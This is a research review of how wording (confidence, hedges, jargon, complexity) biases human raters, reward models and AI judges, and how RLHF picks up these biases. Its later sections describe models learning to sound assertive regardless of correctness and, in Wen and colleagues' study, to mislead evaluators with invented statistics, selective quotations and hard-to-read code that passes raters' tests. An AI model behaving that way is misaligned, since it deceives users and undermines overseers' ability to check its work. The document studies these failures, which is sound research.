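The grammar of a hedge may also matter. In the same paper, Zhou and colleagues report that Kim and colleagues (2024) found that people in a medical setting relied less on hedges with a personal pronoun than on hedges without one. People would then rely less on "I'm not sure, but it may be France" than on "It may be France". This fits what Gaertig and Simmons found about advisers who said they were unsure. However, Terranova and colleagues cite a warning by Steyvers and colleagues (2025) that users may still overestimate a model's confidence when it hedges.

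### Preferring an answer known to be false

Raters may choose a confident wrong answer because they believe it. In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) tested what happens when people know about the falsehood in advance. They ran four experiments on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for short paid tasks, with 300 people who each made five choices between ChatGPT replies.

In one experiment, 71 people compared two replies about an event too recent for ChatGPT to know about. They read in the instructions that ChatGPT acknowledged in one reply that it might not know, and gave false information in the other. They preferred the false reply in 247 of 355 choices (69.6%). Another 80 people made the same kind of choice, then had to say whether a sentence in the reply they had chosen was true or false, with a 30-second wait if they got it wrong. They still preferred the false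 reply in 273 of 400 choices (68.3%).

The other two experiments compared an unmarked reply with a marked version of the same reply, in which true statements were bold and underlined and false ones were grey and crossed out. People preferred the unmarked version in 223 of 370 choices (60.3%), and in 192 of 375 (51.2%) when they also had to verify a sentence. Both versions had the same wording, so these experiments provide little evidence about tone. Participants commented that the markings made fact-checking easier but that the unmarked version looked neater, so many may have chosen it for its appearance.

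People's stated values did not match their choices. Participants rated, on a scale up to 5, how important it was for ChatGPT to provide only accurate information, and how important it was for it to provide information even if incorrect. The ratings were 4.11 and 3.17 among those who chose between a falsehood and an admission without having to verify anything, and 4.8 and 1.25 among those who had to verify a sentence. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues compare this to people who say they prefer healthy food and then choose junk food. However, the contrast in the verification group is so extreme that some participants may have misunderstood the task or paid little attention to it.

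Some published breakdowns are also hard to reconcile with the main results. A table that splits the 355 choices by gender lists 247 as favoring the admission of ignorance over the falsehood. The text and abstract indicate the opposite, so the table's labels are probably swapped. In the verification group, people with a bachelor's degree preferred the falsehood in 76% of choices, and those with a graduate education in only 16%. The graduate figure comes from 44 choices, or about nine people, which is far too few to conclude that education explains the difference.

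### What five choices per person do to the statistics

Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues used a chi-square test that treats every choice as independent. Each person made five, however, so the correction for repeated judgments applies:

corrected z = z / √(1 + 4ρ)

where z is the distance from an even split in standard errors and ρ is the correlation between one person's choices. In the worst case ρ is 1, and five choices count as one:

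| Choice | People | Preferred the false or unmarked reply | z if choices are independent | z in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood or admission | 71 | 69.6% | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| Falsehood or admission, with verification | 80 | 68.3% | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| Unmarked or marked | 74 | 60.3% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Unmarked or marked, with verification | 75 | 51.2% | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The preference for falsehoods over admissions easily passes the 5% significance threshold of 1.96, even in the worst case. The preference for unmarked replies does not pass in the worst case, but it would at any correlation below about 0.77. A correlation of 0.77 or higher is possible, because a person who finds crossed-out text ugly will find it ugly every time.

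The evidence that verification affects the choice between marked and unmarked replies is weaker still. The fall from 60.3% to 51.2% has a z of 2.5 if all choices are independent, but a correlation of just 0.16 between choices would make it non-significant. These corrections also can't account for unusual questions, which would be a serious problem if everyone judged the same five pairs.

### Misled by tone, or unwilling to accept a non-answer

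The false replies that people preferred differed from the admissions in two ways, since they sounded confident and they also answered the question. Different pairs would be needed to tell which of these mattered:

| Pair | What a preference for the first reply would show |
|---|---|
| "Russia definitely has the most time zones" or "Russia perhaps has the most time zones" | People favour confident wording |
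| "Perhaps it is France" or "I don't know" | People favour an answer over none, even an unsure one |
| "Russia definitely has the most time zones" or "I don't know" | Either or both |

Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues tested only pairs like the last. Their verification questions do give some evidence that most people were not misled. After choosing the false reply, participants correctly judged the sentence they were asked about 232 times out of 273, or 85%. If the rest were guessing between two options, the share k who really knew satisfies

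k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.85

so k is about 0.70. Participants answered after making their choice, and some may have worked out the truth only then. Even so, a large share of these choices probably came from people who knew that the reply was false and preferred it anyway.

The reason is less clear. A reply known to be false is no more useful than "I don't know", and it is more dangerous if someone else believes it. Perhaps people were judging how well each reply worked as an answer, as a teacher might give some credit for a serious attempt. They may also have liked the detail in the replies. Confident wording could have made a reply seem better in either case, even though people knew it was false.

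Votes by real users suggest a similar dislike of non-answers. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) analysed 5,240 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. They had GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, rate the answers on 29 properties and used a regression to estimate how much each property affected the votes. They report each result as the probability that an answer wins if it does better on one property and the two answers are otherwise equal, so 50% means that the property makes no difference.

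Admitting limits was among the three least favoured properties for 9 of the 11 kinds of request, including advice, general knowledge and code. Li and colleagues define it as stating that the model cannot do something or has made a mistake, so it covers "I cannot access the internet" but not "perhaps". The dislike was especially clear for unsafe requests, where admitting a limit often means refusing to help. An authoritative tone, which they rated separately, was among the three most favoured only for exam questions and for practical writing such as emails and job applications. Length was among the top three more often, for advice, conversation, general knowledge and code.

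Users reacted only weakly to errors. An answer with fewer severe errors than its rival had a 62.9% chance of winning. The chance was 52.5% for moderate errors and 49.0% for minor ones, which is almost no preference. These figures don't show whether users missed the errors or noticed them and didn't mind. GPT-4-Turbo labelled the errors, and human checkers agreed with 85% of those it listed. Wrong labels pull such estimates towards 50%, so the figures may be too low.

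Preference data suggest that people mind hedges much less than non-answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues counted hedges and boosters in four public datasets that developers had used to train a reward model. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Boosters were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%, so the data don't show a general preference for emphatic language. A text with a hedge was the chosen one about 47% of the time, and a text with a booster about 48%. The texts also differed in content, so the effect of the hedge itself could be smaller than this gap if hedged answers tended to be vague or incomplete, or larger if they tended to be better in other respects.

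## How complex and technical wording changes judgments

Raters flag fewer errors in confident answers, but much less is known about difficult ones, partly because researchers measure difficulty in different ways. The most familiar measure uses only the length of words and sentences. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, developed it for enlisted personnel in the US Navy. The Flesch–Kincaid grade estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

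grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The false sentence "Russia has the most time zones" has 6 words and 7 syllables. Its Flesch-Kincaid grade is about 0.5, so a child in the first year of school should be able to read it. "The Russian Federation observes the greatest number of distinct offsets from Coordinated Universal Time" makes the same false claim in 14 words and 30 syllables. Its grade is 15.2, which corresponds to the third year of university.

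### Long words, technical terms, formality and length

The difficult sentence differs from the plain one in several ways at once. Changing one thing at a time gives these grades:

| Change | Sentence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| None | Russia has the most time zones. | 0.5 |
| More words | When you count up all of the time zones that each country has, Russia has the most. | 4.2 |
| Formal name | The Russian Federation has the most time zones. | 5.2 |
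| Long word | Russia encompasses the most time zones. | 6.4 |
| Technical term | Russia has the most UTC offsets. | 6.4 |

The last two sentences get the same grade, but a reader who has never heard of UTC will understand only one of them. The formula also scores "quasar" and "country" the same because both have two syllables.

Readers associate difficulty with jargon, the amount of information and length. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) gave 16 people, mostly from scientific backgrounds, a slider that made a chatbot's answers simpler or more complex. When they asked for simpler answers, all 16 wanted less jargon, 13 wanted less information and 12 wanted shorter text. Panigrahi and August therefore measured jargon as the share of words missing from a list of 3,000 familiar ones, information as the number of separate facts, and length in characters.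 They left Flesch–Kincaid scores out of their main results because earlier research had found them unreliable.

Asking a model for a more complex answer mainly produces a longer one. Panigrahi and August had five models from 2025 answer 98 scientific questions at five levels, from college student to senior researcher. DeepSeek-V3.1's answers grew longer at every step for 99% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was the best of the five at varying jargon, increased jargon at every step for only 46% of the questions and the amount of information at every step for 33%. A researcher who relies on such instructions to vary complexity may end up testing the effect of length instead.

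Text can be difficult to read without sounding confident. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) found that AI-written articles were harder to read than human-written ones but expressed less certainty.

### People dislike jargon more than reward models do

The best evidence on technical terms comes from Bharadwaj and colleagues, who compared people's preferences with those of reward models. They studied jargon, length, list formatting, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they collected three human judgments on each of 100 RATE pairs.

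The jargon pairs used ordinary one-sentence questions that visitors had asked on Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o rewrote each answer for "a technically proficient audience", then rewrote the result in everyday language for non-experts. Unlike the instructions for changing length, the instructions for these rewrites did not require the model to keep everything else the same.

After Bharadwaj and colleagues removed ties and split votes, 91 pairs remained. A majority of raters preferred the jargon version in 19 of them (20.9%, with a 95% interval of about 14% to 30%). Four reward models scored the jargon version higher in 47.5% of pairs on average, so they did not favor jargon overall, but they also did not mark it down as the raters did.

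The reward models also disagreed with the human majority on more than 50% of individual pairs. Two judges who independently chose jargon at those two rates would disagree on about 48.5%.

Majority votes make people's dislike of jargon look stronger than it was. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate of 77.3%, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. That implies voters were unanimous on only about 29 of the 91 pairs. If every dissenter chose the other answer rather than a tie, between 30% and 44% of individual votes went to the jargon version.

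The direction of the result fits Oppenheimer's finding that needlessly long words lower readers' opinion of a writer. But these pairs test which version raters prefer, not whether they miss errors, because Bharadwaj and colleagues planted no errors and had no reference labels. A rater could dislike the jargon version and still be more likely to overlook a mistake in it.

### How a slight imbalance can become a strong preference

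All four reward models were trained on Skywork, a public preference dataset. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from it. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, that answer was chosen 54.4% of the time.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model can reproduce this imbalance by giving jargon a bonus of

ln(0.544 / 0.456) ≈ 0.18

Raters with this slight tendency would still choose the plain answer in 45.6% of otherwise equal pairs. A reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so the answer with the bonus scores higher in every such pair, and a 54.4% preference in the data becomes a 100% preference in the model.

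Real answers differ in other ways too, and these differences can outweigh the bonus. Suppose they add a random amount with a mean of zero to the gap in scores. The jargon version wins 57% of the time if that amount has a standard deviation of 1, and 96% if the standard deviation is 0.1. Pairs designed to differ in a single feature are closer to the second case, so they can reveal a bonus that has little effect on ordinary comparisons.

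The four reward models preferred jargon far less often than this mechanism alone would predict, so other things they had learned must have lowered its scores. The shift was larger for list formatting. Answers with lists won 65.5% of the training comparisons in which only one answer had a list, but the reward models preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of the controlled pairs. People's majority votes favored the structured version about as often in those pairs, so a strong preference in a reward model does not always depart from human taste.

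Across the five features, the mean correlation between an answer having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. These averages combine features that people liked, such as lists, with ones they disliked, such as jargon, so neither gives the correlation for jargon alone.

Raters in the training data slightly favoured jargon, but people shown the controlled pairs rejected it. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice a feature more when the answers differ in little else. Jargon may also have appeared in the better answers to technical questions, where it was appropriate. The recorded choices do not show whether raters liked the technical terms or the expertise that came with them, and a reward model trained on those choices can learn to reward the terms.

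### Training against jargon

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues added counter-examples to their training data. They took comparisons in which neither answer had jargon and had GPT-4o add jargon to the rejected answer. They kept the original choice, so the answer with jargon always lost. For jargon, they used 750 such comparisons and 250 additional examples from Chatbot Arena.

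They did much the same for the other features. These are the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

| Feature | How often reward models preferred it | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| List formatting | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
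| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |

The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. The method clearly helped with jargon and vagueness, but less with lists and flattery, which the reward models had not favoured more than people did.

Even for jargon, the extra training on counter-examples helped only partly. Afterward, the reward models preferred the jargon version in about 22% of pairs, close to the human figure of 21%. But they still disagreed with people on at least 33% of pairs, close to the 34% expected if models and people chose independently at those rates. The models apparently didn't choose jargon in the same cases as people did. A model that has only learned to penalize jargon could also mark down a technical term that a specialist needs.

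### Articulate answers to programming questions

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023; presented at the CHI conference in 2024) found that articulate style and overlooked errors appeared together in ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. The study used 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another. The free version of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, answered each question, and 52% of its answers contained incorrect information. Its answers were about a quarter longer than the human ones. In a separate sample of 2,000 questions, they were also more formal and used more analytical language.

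Twelve programmers, eleven of them students, rated ChatGPT's answers alongside human ones. They had 20 minutes for up to eight questions, and ChatGPT answered five of the eight incorrectly. Although they could run the code and search the web, except for Stack Overflow, they still failed to identify incorrect answers 39.34% of the time.

That percentage is imprecise because it comes from only 56 pairs of ratings, which gives a margin of error of at least 13 points in either direction. It also does not correspond to any whole number of answers out of 56 or fewer, so it may be an average of the participants' individual rates. There is no false-alarm rate to compare it with.

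Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 34.82% of the time, and 77.27% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. But Kabir and colleagues had chosen eight questions on which ChatGPT was wrong 62.5% of the time. If participants saw these questions about equally often, about 62.5% of the preferred ChatGPT answers would have been wrong even if preferences were unrelated to accuracy. With only around 20 such preferences, the difference between 62.5% and 77% could easily be due to chance.

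When Kabir and colleagues asked why participants had missed errors, seven of the twelve mentioned logical explanations and solutions that were comprehensive and easy to read. Ease of reading is nearly the opposite of complexity. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) similarly concludes that fluent language and citations can mask factual errors. Both studies suggest that readers can miss errors in clear, well-organized prose, but neither tests the same errors in both clear and difficult wording.

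Six participants blamed their own lack of expertise. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between knowing a topic and catching errors in answers about it, but even a strong link could go undetected with only twelve participants.

### Formal and casual answers of similar length

Kamoda, Asai and colleagues came closer to comparing styles directly in *Quantifying the Influence of Evaluation Aspects on Long-Form Response Assessment* (COLING 2025). They took 300 questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", an internet forum for simple explanations, and had ChatGPT answer each one twice in 75 to 100 words. They gave no style instructions for one answer. For the other, they requested a slightly casual tone, easy vocabulary and an explanation that people outside the field could understand. The two sets of answers had almost the same average length.

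For each question, three Mechanical Turk workers chose the best answer from these two and two written by people. They chose the formal one 47.1% of the time and the casual one 35.9%. With 900 votes, the difference is probably not due to chance. This result is compatible with the dislike of jargon, since "formal" here meant ChatGPT's usual style, which need not be hard to read. Chatty openings such as "Have you ever listened to a recording of your own voice and cringed" may also have put some people off the casual answers.

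Kamoda and colleagues also had the workers rate every answer's accuracy, amount of information, formality and overall acceptability. They used the first three ratings to predict acceptability on a scale from 0 to 3, with weights of 2.05 for accuracy, 0.74 for information and 0.34 for formality. Each weight is the number of points an answer loses by having the worst rating instead of the ideal one. An answer could lose points for being either too formal or too casual, so the formality weight does not measure whether people generally favour formal language.

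The low weight also doesn't show that formality has no effect on judgments of accuracy. The same workers rated both formality and accuracy, so if formal wording made a false answer look true, it would raise the accuracy rating, and the effect would be attributed to accuracy in the analysis. Workers agreed less about accuracy than about anything else they rated, with a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.31. Kamoda and colleagues gave the workers search results to check against but had no separate reference labels, so they could not measure how often workers missed errors.

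### Whether difficulty itself hides errors

The evidence on complexity is much weaker than the evidence on assertiveness. No one appears to have run an experiment on difficult wording like the one Park and colleagues ran on tone. Hosking and colleagues' comparison of simple and complex answers was too small to settle the question, and Weisberg and colleagues did not ask people to find false statements.

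The closest evidence that hard-to-read answers hide errors comes from school mathematics. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model using rewards that depended only on whether its final answers were correct. Its solutions grew longer as it began solving each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was valid. They could reliably tell right from wrong in solutions written before this training, but were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve.

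Hard-to-follow text can therefore lead hurried checkers to misjudge solutions. But the solutions changed in length and structure as well as wording, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of complex language. The overall accuracy figures also don't show whether contractors accepted more wrong solutions or rejected more right ones.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would ask people to find planted errors in answers that differ only in how difficult the wording is. Each answer would have a plain version, a version with long but familiar words, and a version with technical terms. All three would make the same claims in the same number of words, without words that express doubt or certainty. Half of the answers would contain an error. Long words make an answer longer even when the word count is fixed, so the researcher should also record reading time.

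The experiment should include both errors in plain words and errors in technical terms, and analyse them separately, because raters may miss them for different reasons. If an answer gives Russia nine time zones instead of eleven, the word "nine" can stay the same in every version. If raters then miss the error more often in the difficult versions, the surrounding language must have made them less likely to notice or question it. When the error is in a technical term, raters may miss it simply because they don't know the term.

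The errors should also be equally hard to find. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) distinguishes errors that readers can detect from context, those that require outside knowledge, and those that are hard to detect even with it. For example, a record human body weight of 635 grams instead of 635 kilograms looks wrong even to someone who has never heard of the record.

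Raters should identify the error as well as say whether they suspected one. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of chatbots that ask clarifying questions, participants whose chatbot asked none named the planted fault in 38% of faulty responses. They later said they had noticed it in 50%, or 73% counting responses in which they had only suspected that something was wrong. Difficult wording could make raters more suspicious but less able to say what is wrong, and a single yes-or-no question would not reveal this. After each verdict, the researcher could also ask whether the rater understood the answer, to distinguish people who trusted it from those who gave up.

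To test the effect of expertise, the researcher could recruit nurses and electricians and give both groups answers about medicine and wiring. Each group would be expert in one subject but not the other. Comparing experts with the general public would be easier, but those two groups might also differ in education or how carefully they read.

Testing whether technical terms affect experts and non-experts differently takes a large sample. For example, technical terms might reduce the share of errors that non-experts flag from 50% to 40% but leave experts at 50%. Detecting that difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about 780 independent judgments of wrong answers for each of the four combinations of expertise and wording, or roughly 3,100 in total. Adding as many judgments of correct answers would bring the total to 6,200. Testing only non-experts would take about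 770 judgments of wrong answers and as many of correct ones.

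## What models learn from judgments swayed by wording

A reward model trained on raters' choices can learn their preference for confident wording. A language model trained against that reward model can then learn to sound confident whether or not its answers are correct.

### How sounding sure earns reward

Suppose a rater's score for an answer rises by 1.0 if the answer is correct and by 0.6 if it is assertive. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between two scores into the chance that the rater prefers the first answer:

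| First answer | Second answer | Gap in scores | First answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, assertive | Wrong, hedged | 1.6 | 83% |
| Correct, assertive | Wrong, assertive | 1.0 | 73% |
| Wrong, assertive | Wrong, hedged | 0.6 | 65% |
| Correct, hedged | Wrong, assertive | 0.4 | 60% |

When only the wrong answer is worded assertively, the correct answer's advantage falls to 60%. When both answers are wrong and differ only in tone, the assertive one wins 65% of the time.

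If a reward model learns these scores, a language model's average reward on a question is

expected reward = 1.0 × p + 0.6 × s

where p is the chance that its answer is correct and s is the chance that it is assertive. Raising p takes knowledge or better reasoning, while raising s only takes different words. On questions that a model gets right 30% of the time, it earns 0.3 by hedging and 0.9 by sounding sure. To earn 0.9 while still hedging, it would have to get 90% of them right.

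Training on these judgments does not necessarily make a model less accurate, because correct answers still score higher than wrong ones. But it makes the model's tone less useful for judging whether an answer is right. Suppose that before training, a model sounded sure in 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. It would score highest by sounding sure in all of them, and readers could then no longer use its confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones.

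Training can make a model more assertive even if few of its answers are assertive at first. Suppose one in five of its answers is assertive, and it writes 16 answers to a question it cannot solve. The chance that at least one is assertive is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or 97%. The reward model ranks an assertive answer first, and training makes answers like it more common.

Raters who catch confident errors push the other way, since people judge a confident speaker more harshly after seeing a mistake. Suppose assertiveness subtracts 0.6 whenever the rater catches an error and adds 0.6 otherwise. The average gain from sounding sure is then

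gain = 0.6 × (1 − 2c)

where c is the share of all answers, right and wrong, in which raters catch an error. Sounding sure pays unless c is above one half. For the model that is right 30% of the time, raters would have to catch more than 71% of its errors. A model that is right more than half the time gains from sounding sure even if raters catch every error it makes.

### What raters' choices reward

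In real data, single features have weaker effects than in this example. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, including how truthful, polite and authoritative they were. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each feature affected the choice when the others were equal. No feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. A rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to a bonus of 0.24 in the score, less than half the 0.6 above.

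Raters were more likely to choose answers that were truthful or that matched the user's beliefs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of their choices, but in some of Sharma and colleagues' checks, how authoritative an answer sounded was a stronger one. The regression may understate the role of tone because GPT-4 judged truthfulness without reference labels. If a confident tone led GPT-4 to label a false answer as the more truthful one, the analysis would attribute the rater's choice to truthfulness when it was due to tone.

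An average preference for a feature can be reasonable. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used three datasets to re-examine whether preference data reward flattery. Preferred answers agreed with users somewhat more on average, but ties were common, and the difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate. Assertiveness could follow the same pattern, since a confident tone suits an answer based on good evidence.

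Sharma and colleagues also wrote questions in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, then had crowdworkers choose between an answer that corrected the user with an explanation and one that argued persuasively for the misconception. The crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became more plausible. The preference model (another name for a reward model) behind Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023, scored the false answer higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. When the correction came without an explanation, the preference model scored the false answer higher 95% of the time across all the misconceptions.

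These false answers were unusually persuasive, since each was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. They also agreed with the user and gave reasons, so their success can't be attributed to a confident tone alone.

### Reward models dislike hedges more than raters do

Hedged texts did only slightly worse than others in the four preference datasets that Zhou and colleagues studied, but a reward model trained on those datasets penalized hedges heavily. They tested the model on questions about capital cities, each followed by the opening of a reply. Plain openings such as "The answer is" scored 4.03 on average, those expressing certainty 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged openings means that the plain one should be preferred 99.7% of the time. However, the openings stopped before the answer, and a reward model may score incomplete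 replies unreliably.

Newer reward models also penalize hedging when they score complete answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the top model in a public ranking. They put either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before the same answer. All five models scored the direct version higher, even when the answer was wrong. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at scoring it above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

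Very little data may be enough to create such a bias. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, trained reward models on about 71,600 comparisons plus a small number in which the answer with a list always won. When these additions made up 0.7% of the data, or about 500 comparisons, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. Language models trained against the biased reward models then used more of the favoured formatting. Lists are easier to recognize than assertiveness, so these figures may not apply to tone.

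Zhou and colleagues also compared models before and after RLHF. When asked to say how certain they were, the earlier versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 used more hedges than boosters, while the reverse was true of the versions with RLHF. This is better evidence than Hosking and colleagues' comparison of Llama 2 with another company's model, because the models in each pair came from the same family. It still doesn't completely isolate the effect of RLHF, because the Llama 2 versions, for example, also differed in whether they had been trained on example answers.

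### Rewarding confidence only when it is deserved

Reward models give higher scores to answers that express more confidence, whether in words or in numbers. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, added a line such as "Confidence: 9" or "Confidence: 2" to otherwise identical answers. The reward models they tested consistently scored the version with the higher number higher, whether people had chosen or rejected the original answer.

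Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. The first retrains the reward model on answers with random confidence scores, so that it learns to prefer high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. The second leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during RLHF:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − r̄) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer without its confidence line, r̄ is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Stating high confidence raises the reward only when the answer scores above average. If an answer scores 0.5 above average, stating 90% confidence adds 0.4. If it scores 0.5 below average, stating 90% subtracts 0.4 and stating 10% adds 0.4.

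Neither correction requires anyone to check which answers are true. This makes both easier to apply, but it also means they treat an answer as good if raters chose it or the reward model scored it highly. If raters chose the confident but false answer about Russia, the corrections would teach the model to express even more confidence in it.

The results for Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, show a second limit. The gap in the table is the average distance between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy, in percentage points:

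| Test | Standard RLHF | Retrained reward model | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | 76% right, gap 17 | 77% right, gap 12 | 77% right, gap 5 |
| Questions that invite misconceptions | 47% right, gap 43 | 47% right, gap 40 | 45% right, gap 35 |
| School mathematics, answer only | 11% right, gap 88 | 12% right, gap 84 | 10% right, gap 80 |

The corrections worked well on the easiest test and poorly on the hardest. In mathematics, even the better correction left a model with a stated confidence of about 91% that was right about 10% of the time. When the model could write out its working, the gap fell from 26 points to 15.

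The corrections also did little to make the model more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, and mostly taught it to state lower confidence. If a model's confidence is uninformative, a randomly chosen right answer has a 50% chance of having a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This figure was between 49% and 58% in all nine cells of the table.

Fein and colleagues corrected how reward models score hedging without retraining them. A reward model converts each text into a long list of numbers before scoring it. The researchers averaged these lists separately for hedged and direct answers, used the difference between the two averages to represent hedging, and removed that component from every list. Afterwards, the models scored direct wording higher on questions where they could identify the right answer and hedged wording higher where they could not.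 Their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%.

The same method gave mixed results on stated confidence. It raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one reward model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another when applied at the same strength.

### When training makes errors harder to catch

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people judge a model's answers less accurately after RLHF. They used two tasks with known answers and showed raters the same model's output from before and after training, without telling them which was which.

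In the first task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues hired 35 raters through Upwork, a site for freelancers. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right and earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for an incorrect one. They could consult the passage, but most people would need about 15 minutes to read it in full.

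In the second task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether the program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. They earned up to $9 per decision, depending on whether they were right and how confident they said they were.

Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two ways. One reward model learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. Since raters in a pilot wrote only two or three simple tests per program, they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups, but raters approved more of the output and made more mistakes:

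| Setup | Change in approval | Raters' decisions that were wrong | Missed-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, rewards from similar judgments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, rewards from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first setup, raters did worse than chance after the model was trained. The missed-error rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a difference in question difficulty can't explain the rise.

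Raters might simply have become more willing to approve everything, which would be a higher flagging threshold and not a loss of sensitivity. The figures in the table can test this. If the share of correct outputs stayed the same,

change in wrong outputs approved = (change in approval + change in wrong decisions) / 2

change in right outputs approved = (change in approval − change in wrong decisions) / 2

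In the first setup, raters approved about 11 more wrong outputs and 5 fewer right ones out of every 100. With rewards from Chatbot Arena, they approved about 8 more wrong outputs and 1 more right one. In programming, they approved about 14 more wrong outputs but did not approve more right ones. If the raters had only become more willing to approve outputs, both numbers would have risen, so they had become worse at telling right from wrong.

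Raters put at least as much effort into checking the model's work after its training as before. In question answering, they used the full three minutes both times. In programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setup, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people.

Training changed more than the model's tone. The trained model invented more convincing statistics and quotations than before, and it picked out fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. It also stopped contradicting itself and made subtler mistakes about cause and effect. Its programs passed the raters' tests while failing others, and they were harder to read because they had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. One wrong program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8%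 of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the version from before training.

The study shows that RLHF can make errors harder to catch, but it doesn't show how much confident wording contributes. Complexity can also hide errors, but raters might have approved the unreadable programs just as often if they had been easy to read, because the programs passed the tests.

Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and raters had little time to check answers. Stronger models might find more right answers instead of more convincing defenses of wrong ones, and raters with an hour might catch the fabrications. Wen and colleagues also trained comparison models on actual correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the flawed reward probably caused the misleading answers.

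### Whether AI judges avoid the problem

An AI judge doesn't tire, but it may have its own habits about tone. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes a test of five models that marked answers as right or wrong. They had the correct answer in front of them, so tone should not have mattered. For GPT-4o, marking answers that GPT-4 had written, the results were:

| Wording | Right answers marked wrong | Wrong answers marked wrong |
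|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7.3% | 82.1% |
| With a booster | 8.8% | 83.3% |
| With a hedge | 26.3% | 88.6% |

Hedges made GPT-4o more likely to mark any answer wrong. In signal detection terms, its flagging threshold (c) fell from 0.27 to −0.29 and its sensitivity (d′) fell from 2.37 to 1.84. With both changes, it caught a few more errors but also rejected many right answers. The effect varied widely among the other judges. Llama 3 8B rejected more than half of the hedged right answers, while GPT-4 Turbo's judgments hardly changed.

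Some of the hedges may have been too strong for a fair test. One was "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a strict judge could take as declining to answer.

The bias can reverse a comparison between models. Llama 3 70B chose GPT-4o's answers over those of the weaker GPT-3.5 in 58.6% of cases, but in only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers.

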